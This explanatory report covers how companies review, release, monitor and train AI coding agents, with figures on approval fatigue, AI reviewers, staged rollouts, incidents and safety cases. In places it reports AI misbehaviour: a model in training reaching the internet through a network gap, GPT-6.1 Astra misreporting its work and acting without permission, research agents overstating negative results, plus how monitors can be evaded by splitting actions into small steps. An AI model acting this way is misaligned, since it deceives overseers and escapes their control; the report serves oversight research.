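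Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic engineers call this decline "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An automated classifier that Anthropic was about to turn on by default blocked 89% of the same commands.

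The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and the 89% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Still, the gap is probably too large for these problems to reverse.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but this figure is hard to interpret on its own because most commands are harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user probably has an opinion about that, while a single command is often hard to judge out of context. If this explains the difference, an engineer who reviews a patch will give more attention to one question about its purpose than to fifty about its steps.

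According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), developers in open-source projects closed most pull requests co-written with AI without explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Their changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, while the reverse was true of code that people wrote alone. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code but receive fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts.

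At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, which suggests that people don't always read AI-written code less closely. The volume of changes may matter more than who or what wrote them.

### AI reviewers

If people can't review changes fast enough, an AI can do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

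This result is better than it may sound, because every one of those bugs had passed the checks of its day and reached the public. But Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, and a reviewer that flags half of all changes would catch many bugs. The company also says that excellent engineers wrote the code, whereas Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. The reviewer, which is also Claude, therefore mostly checks Claude's work, and the one-third figure may not hold there.

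Models can also rate their own work too highly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested how ten models rated patches and other actions when the work appeared in different places in the conversation. In one coding test, a model that saw a patch in a new conversation separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its own patch in the same reply that contained it, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next reply. The ratings rose most for patches that didn't work. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

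Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation had little effect. The bias came from where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had actually written the patch. In some computer-use tests, however, models also underrated the risk of actions that the researchers had only presented as the model's own. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

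In the coding test, the bias almost vanished when a model rated another model's patches, even when the patch was placed in the rating model's own side of the conversation. A company can therefore overestimate its AI reviewer by testing it on patches from elsewhere. The reviewer has to be tested on its own patches, in the same setup as in production.

The 0.99 is much higher than anyone should expect in practice. Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.6 when a second agent judged finished patches for harder problems. The drop is the more useful result, and opening a new conversation for each review takes little effort and avoids most of it.

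A new conversation may remove the leniency without making the model better at finding faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude had produced, then asked models to list what was wrong. Claude did only slightly better in a new conversation than in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether a different model helps

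Song also tried reviewers from other companies. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. These figures are suggestive at best, because Song is the sole author, the work has not been peer reviewed, and some of the records of Claude's reviews are of uncertain origin.

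*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations somewhat better by having each of two models review the other's code. On 116 programming problems, one model wrote a program and a reviewer returned either the same program or a corrected one. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
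|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

In the two mixed pairs, review helped only when the reviewer was stronger than the writer. Claude, the stronger model, repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5 that had worked, while GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Claude working alone also beat GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost, so a company that has both models should probably have the stronger one write the code.

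Much of the harm came from letting the reviewer replace the program without testing the new version. In a maintenance loop, an AI reviewer should either return comments or submit its corrected version to the full test sequence, like any other patch.

Adding more models helps less than one might hope, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula for n judges with average correlation ρ, the panel is worth

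n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

independent judges, which matches their estimate. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, according to Song, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A company should choose its AI reviewer for skill first. If two are about equally good, it should choose one from a different developer than the model that wrote the change.

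### What happens to 60 defects

Suppose a batch of AI-written patches contains 60 defects that the tests missed. An automated reviewer catches a third of them, which leaves 40. If human reviewers are attentive and catch half of the rest, 20 defects reach customers. If they are in a hurry and catch only a fifth, 32 do.

Both figures are too optimistic because they are based on the assumption that people find the remaining 40 defects as easily as they would have found the original 60. The automated reviewer will have removed mostly the obvious ones. Suppose 30 of the 60 defects are obvious and 30 are subtle, and the reviewer catches 18 obvious ones and 2 subtle ones. That leaves 12 obvious and 28 subtle defects.

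Attentive reviewers who catch 80% of obvious defects and 20% of subtle ones would catch half of the original batch, but only about 15 of the remaining 40. Hurried reviewers who catch 36% of obvious defects and 4% of subtle ones would catch a fifth of the original batch, but only about 5 of the remaining 40.

| Defects that reach customers | Attentive people | Hurried people |
|---|---|---|
| If the leftover defects are no harder to find | 20 | 32 |
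| If the automated reviewer has taken mostly the obvious ones | About 25 | About 35 |

The testers in Anthropic's experiment shared such blind spots with the classifier. They refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (about 5%). If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's decisions, the expected number of refusals among those 116 would have been about 16.

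The automated reviewer may also catch less than a third of the defects. If the same model wrote the patches, it has probably already removed the defects it can easily recognise. If it catches only 10 of the 60, attentive people will still miss 25, or more if the remaining defects are harder to find.

People may also relax because the automated reviewer has approved a patch. Attentive people working without it would leave 30 defects, while hurried people working with it would leave 32 on the optimistic assumption and 35 on the other. So an AI reviewer that catches a third of all defects can still make the process worse. For the riskiest patches, it may be wise for the engineer to write down her own view before seeing the AI's report.

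### Competent work on a bad answer

Counting defects also assumes that the patch was worth building. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, GPU time and $3,000 for model use. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

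The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on data they had hand-picked or made up. They then presented the negative results as findings. One author wrote that an agent had gone from a few failed attempts to claiming that no method could work.

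The agents also had AI reviewers, which worked better than one might expect. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of rethinking the experiments. When an outside AI tool was more lenient, the agents gave its assessment too much weight.

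An engineer could easily get the same kind of report on a patch, with twenty correct comments and no indication that the fourth should block the patch. A large part of her job is deciding which problems are serious enough to do that.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to do the research. The AI reviewers saw no good papers, so they may reject every paper. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the failures are less likely to be due to one model or scaffold. The researchers plan to try newer models. Repairing a tool with a known symptom is far easier to judge than open-ended research, so the result is most relevant to changes without a clear test, such as a redesign of the agent's memory.

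### Practical remedies

| Remedy | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller patches | A person can follow each line and its purpose | Ten small patches can hide one large change, so the company should split them by purpose and not by length |
| Review by risk | Careful reading goes to the changes that could do most harm | Somebody has to grade the risk correctly |
| Required evidence | The reviewer can rerun the failure before and after the patch | The agent chooses what to show, and no evidence of this kind says whether anybody wanted the change |
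| Limits on volume | Each patch gets enough time | Some good patches have to wait |
| Named responsibility | One person has a reason to look closely | It becomes a formality if she has no time or can't refuse |

Limits on volume should probably come first, because the other remedies all depend on people having time to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on no more patches as the load doubled, so the rest were approved quickly or not at all. A company could cap the number of patches awaiting review. When the queue is full, the agent would stop drafting new patches and gather better evidence for those already waiting.

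A cap also forces the company to decide what goes unread instead of leaving it to chance. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer look at. They also suggest setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. Patch size also needs monitoring. At their company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and each reviewer had more pull requests to read.

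Some psychological evidence supports naming a responsible person. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system's advice more carefully. But naming someone doesn't show that they understand the change. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

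Their remedy is a *comprehension audit*, which resembles an oral exam. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it for up to ninety minutes. Those people must explain what it does, why they built it that way and how it fails, without using AI to answer. For each important part, at least one of them must understand it and have understood it when the team approved the work. If they fail, the team may not release anything that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

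Auditors wouldn't need to audit everything. If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If they fail to understand a twentieth, the same chance requires 90 audits. The scheme is only a proposal, and it could slow a company down considerably. It could also reward people who explain things well over people who have read the code. A small company could try a lighter version, picking two approved patches a month and asking whoever approved each one to explain it to a colleague.

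Reviewers can understand a patch and still miss its defects, so the company should separately measure how often they catch them. It can plant known defects in a few patches each month, block those patches from reaching customers, and record the share of defects that reviewers find. If that share falls as the review queue grows, the cap on patch volume is too high.

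## Releasing a change, watching it and undoing it

In the original example, the engineer turned on the second draft of the editing tool for 5% of jobs and restored the old one when failures appeared on the second day. She could do this because she had kept the old tool ready and was comparing failures as they came in.

### From approval to full release

The company first records a version of the whole system, including the model, prompts, tools, control code, settings and memory format. A copy of the old editing tool isn't enough, because the model's provider might update the model in the same week that the company changes the tool. Either change could then explain a rise in failures, and nobody would have tested the old tool with the new model.

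The company then starts a *staged rollout*, releasing the change to a small share of jobs and expanding it if nothing goes wrong. The other jobs stay on the old version, which gives the engineer a fair comparison. If she compared the new tool with last week's failure rate instead, she might blame it for failures caused by a batch of unusually hard jobs.

She should write down the stopping rules before the release starts, because someone who wants a patch to succeed can usually find a reason to wait another day. A program can then apply the rules at night. A plan for the editing tool might look like this:

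| Jobs on the new tool | Minimum time | Added reason to restore the old tool |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own jobs | One day | Any line changes outside the edited passage |
| 5% | Two days | Several failures in a row on one kind of file |
| 50% | One week | A failure rate clearly above the old tool's |
| 100% | Two weeks, with the old tool still ready | A rise in customers' complaints |

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the engineer looks at the figures ten times and acts the first time the difference passes the usual 5% test, a patch with no effect has about a 19% chance of appearing to have one. This method is tolerable for deciding whether to stop a release, since a false alarm only delays the release, but it is a bad way to decide whether a patch has improved anything.

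She also has to choose whether to randomly assign jobs or customers to the new tool. Assigning jobs exposes every busy customer to it. Assigning customers gives each one consistent behaviour, but may leave out the one customer whose files would break the new tool.

### How many requests it takes to notice a fault

Suppose 1% of requests fail on the old version and 1.5% on the new one. A common rule of thumb gives the number of requests needed in each group as

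n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. Here that is

16 × 0.0125 × 0.9875 ÷ 0.005² = 7,900.

With this many requests, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good (its *significance level*). By then the new version has caused about 40 extra failures (7,900 × 0.005).

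| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Requests in each group | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 291 | 12 |
| 2% | 2,364 | 24 |
| 1.5% | 7,900 | 40 |
| 1.1% | About 166,000 | 166 |

The smaller the fault, the more failures it causes before anyone can be confident that it exists. Releasing the change to fewer customers doesn't reduce that number. If the company handles 10,000 jobs a day, it takes 16 days to test the change on 7,900 jobs at 5% of traffic and less than two days at 50%, but the fault causes about 40 extra failures either way.

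A small first stage limits the damage from severe faults. If the new tool ruined a file in every job and the engineer took an hour to notice and restore the old tool, a 5% release would ruin about 21 files and a full release would ruin more than 400. It therefore makes sense to start small for a day or two and then widen quickly.

The formula also assumes that failures are spread evenly, but the failures on files with mixed line endings were not. If one request in 500 involves such files and all of those requests fail, the overall failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, and detecting that takes about 43,500 requests in each group. An engineer who sorts results by kind of file would see four failures in a row on these files after about 2,000 requests. Sorting in many ways also turns up more patterns that are due to chance, so she should reproduce a suspicious pattern before acting on it,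 unless waiting could do harm.

### What restoring the old version can't undo

Restoring the old code doesn't bring back an email or a payment that the agent sent to the wrong place. Deleted data comes back only if someone kept a copy, and even then the customer may have worked with the wrong figures for a week.

Some changes also can't be undone just by restoring the old version. If the new version saves the agent's notes in a format that the old version can't read properly, the restored agent may lose its memory or misread it. Before the release, the company should practise undoing the change on a copy of the system, including with data that the new version has written.

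The company can make many actions reversible by delaying them. The scaffold can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days. For actions it can't delay, the company can run the new version in *shadow mode*, where the new version receives real jobs but a program records its actions instead of carrying them out. This works well for single decisions, such as whether to refund a customer, but less well for long jobs, because after the first action that isn't carried out, the agent no longer sees what would really have happened.

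### Six faults in Anthropic's own products

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults that it introduced into its own products. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the servers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the software around the model, much like the changes a coding agent might propose to its own software.

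| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September, and on all platforms by 18 September | Worse answers, with 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests misrouted in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
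| New code for choosing the next token | Late August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | The most probable token sometimes disappeared |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Faster but less intelligent work |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices |
| A limit on the length of Claude's messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

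Users noticed first in both cases, but Anthropic couldn't initially tell their complaints from the usual ones. It undid the length limit fastest because it was already investigating and ran a broader set of tests that removed one line of the prompt at a time.

In 2025 Anthropic already released changes to small "canary" groups first, but the table of sample sizes suggests why that may not have been enough to catch the routing error. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose a fifth of those got noticeably worse answers, and 1% of all answers were already that bad. The overall rate of bad answers would rise to 1.16%, and detecting that rise would take about 67,000 requests in each group. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

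A fault can also get worse long after its release. On 29 August, a change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but nobody immediately connected them with such a routine change. A dated record of every change, shown beside the complaints, would have made the connection easier to see.

The token fault began when engineers removed a workaround that they had added in December 2024 for a similar problem. They took it out when they rewrote the code in August, believing that they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in other software. An agent that cleans up its own scaffold could easily make the same mistake, so each workaround needs a note of the failure it prevents and a test that reproduces that failure.

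The April 2026 faults got past more checks. The change to idle sessions passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from people trying to reproduce it. Finding the cause took over a week. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug in the original code when it was also given the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic does not report the number of false alarms.

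The length limit shows the risk of treating prompt changes as minor. The instruction was for Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers, and it had passed several weeks of internal testing. A program that approves any prompt change whose tests pass would have approved it. That policy can still work if the tests are broad and the rollout is gradual. For changes that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic has since promised broad tests, a gradual rollout and a waiting period.

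LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving users without an explanation for seven weeks, which led many to assume the problem was their own. The criticism is partly unfair, because Anthropic had explained the lower reasoning default in the product when it made the change. But Anthropic didn't notify users of the other two faults in this way, and a prompt public warning might have led to better reports from users.

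### Watching agents while they work

A rollout can show that a version usually behaves well, but that version can still do something harmful on an unusual job, so the company also has to watch individual actions.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, Mint reports. That month it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. Another automated system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000, according to Business Today. These are the roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week mentioned earlier, about 50 of which go to people.

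These figures are a poor measure of how many harmful actions get through. Suppose half of the month's 21,000 or so blocked actions were harmful. The monitor would have missed about 1,200 harmful actions if it catches 90% of them, or about 95,000 if it catches 10%, and the published block rate would be the same in both cases. That rate would fall if agents split their work into more small harmless steps, even if they did just as much damage.

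The number of cases sent to people has the same weakness, because people see only what the automated systems pass on. As with self-reports, reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't reveal much. The flagging rate implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so even if reviewers read 1,000 unflagged ones and found nothing wrong, 150,000 or more bad ones could remain. Planting harmful actions would again give a more useful figure.

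According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for the activity it covers.

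*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central switch for research jobs that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Each job has a number, and the software that runs the model keeps checking whether that job may continue. When a person or a monitor decides to stop a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no research job can use a model.

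The switch is fast, but under the August targets nearly an hour could pass before anyone used it. Anthropic avoids this delay by checking each action before it happens. But the monitor doing the check usually has only seconds and can't take the agent's later actions into account, so a company also needs the slower review.

### Deciding whether to release a model or keep training it

A new model changes far more than a new editing tool does, and it can do harm before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next: research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders.

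Releasing a model inside the company deserves as much care as releasing it to the public. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a model that slipped out of control") points out that employees can connect a model to Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. If the model also does AI research, it may already be working on its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

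OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without asking permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). An agent with these faults would be a poor choice for maintaining its own software, however well it could code, because the loop depends on honest reports and respect for limits.

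### Thresholds for automated AI research

The large AI companies have said in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement one of three abilities it tracks, with two levels called High and Critical. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels for AI research.

| Company | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
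|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | The model can fully automate AI research, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Sufficient safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model |
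| Anthropic (2026) | AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress | Under the 2025 policy, a written case that Anthropic had reduced the main risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost | Safety councils or similar bodies review and approve a response plan |

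The responses in the last two rows come from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so the older promise isn't a reliable guide to what it would do now. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the people who would lose most from a delay make the decision, although the committee can question it.

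It is also hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if its AI raised staff productivity by about ten times as much as it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Ten times a fourfold speed-up would mean people working 40 times as fast, and its guess is that about five times as fast would be enough.

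A simple model shows how much depends on one assumption. Let a be the share of progress that is limited by people's working speed, with the rest limited by things like waiting for experiments. If people work s times as fast, overall progress speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s).

This equals 2 at s = 5 if a is about 63%, and at s = 40 if a is about 51%. Nobody can measure a precisely enough to tell those two values apart, so two careful people could disagree about whether the threshold is close or very far away. Yet a true fourfold speed-up would already make progress about 1.6 times as fast with the lower value of a and 1.9 times as fast with the higher one. Real research is more complicated, since faster workers can also find ways to need fewer experiments, but a company shouldn't treat a distant threshold as evidence that little has changed.

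### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

Most of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the framing of the questions, the coarse answer options and the small sample. Even if all 15 people in a random sample said that a model couldn't do their job, as many as 18% of their colleagues could disagree. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

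The report also didn't consider that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely, which could be dangerous too.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This is a reasonable way to judge the model's risk, but someone deciding whether to release the model wouldn't have that evidence yet. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months by the time of the review. The review still exposed errors that Anthropic could correct in later reports, but it would have to come before the release to work as an approval gate.

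### Safety cases before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use such arguments to justify developing a model as well as deploying it.

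In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning to have structured safety documents before it continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.) OpenAI admitted that its documents are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and that this rigour is difficult to achieve because more capable models are unpredictable.

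A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet. The evidence would include attempts to break out, preferably by a strong model told to try. The September proposals cover such tests of the sandbox, monitoring and the training tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposals also include records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later.

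IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety principles for frontier AI training") reports that several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI also wants to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, such as into another model's training data, because just stopping the misaligned model wouldn't undo its influence.

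The evidence has to be current. On 20 September, just before the announcement, a model in training used a gap in the network settings to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A safety case that relied on the sandbox would have been wrong from the moment the gap appeared, however carefully it had been reviewed. Someone therefore has to retest the main claims throughout a run and stop the run if one fails.

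The September proposals covered only this kind of training, not deployment. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents, and Control Room can stop such jobs. This is an advance on a written promise, but the company still approves its own safety cases. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left, has said that the company moves from launch to launch without the care he thinks it needs. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants several independent layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster.

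OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared thresholds for all developers. Before a model crossed one, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The thresholds would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. They would also miss most gains from a better scaffold, since the scaffold doesn't change how well the model predicts text.

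### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state.

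The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of both. The framework covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight.

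Neither law requires a regulator to approve a training run before it continues. California's act requires developers to say how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. The EU code goes further by asking signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases. But an outside check like METR's on a decision to keep training an unreleased model still depends mostly on the company's willingness to share its evidence.

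## Letting a system help train itself or its successor

So far, the coding agent has changed only its scaffold. The company could also train the model further on 50,000 of the agent's successful jobs, and let the agent choose the jobs, write extra examples and grade the results. The agent would then be helping to train the model that its next version runs on.

Developers already use models to help with training. Anthropic explained in 2023 that Claude learned to critique and revise its own answers using written principles. A model, instead of a person, then chose the less harmful of two answers. Newer experiments let agents design the training.

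### Why training is harder to control than a patch

Nobody can read a change to the weights, and the training examples, which a reviewer might read instead, can have effects that no reader would predict. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which this happened. In one, a model trained on insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated requests. In the other, a model passed on traits such as a preference for owls through unrelated training data, such as sequences of numbers.

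A patch to the editing tool can also have side effects, but an engineer can list the jobs that use the tool. Every job uses the weights, so a company that trains its agent to finish more jobs also has to test the agent's honesty, its care with customers' files and any other behavior the company wants to keep.

Training can also distort the reports that the maintenance loop depends on. In the earlier example, the agent reported 36 of the 40 runs that contained a serious fault. If training on "successful" jobs makes it less likely to report failures, it may report only 24. The engineer would see a third fewer true reports and might conclude that the agent had improved. She can check by planting the same known faults before and after the training and comparing how many the agent reports.

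The training may also change the agent's later proposals. If it favoured quick jobs, the agent may choose even more of them for the next round. The company can have the old model choose from the same jobs, so that a person can examine where the two selections differ.

### Agents that correct other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could reduce *alignment failures*, cases in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The latest version of the paper has a narrower title than the first, which seems right because public tests already existed for all ten failures in the study.

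| Failure | Behaviour that the agents tried to reduce | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | New questions, with repeated pressure from the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result | Tasks that require tools |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps for a needless advantage | Different text games |
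| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | Scenes with different occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under EU data-protection law |
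| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | Text adventures that set rewards against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, saw the score and tried again. They could change the training method and the data, but couldn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. Before training, the agent wrote a short paper on its method, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. The agent couldn't rewrite the paper after seeing the result.

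The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed:

c = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 90%, 90% and 1% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%, so an agent couldn't score well if it neglected one benchmark.

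In a summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method with the best held-out score, and it still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly every comparison using Petri, a tool that generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The Petri result is the least open to selection bias, because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the methods.

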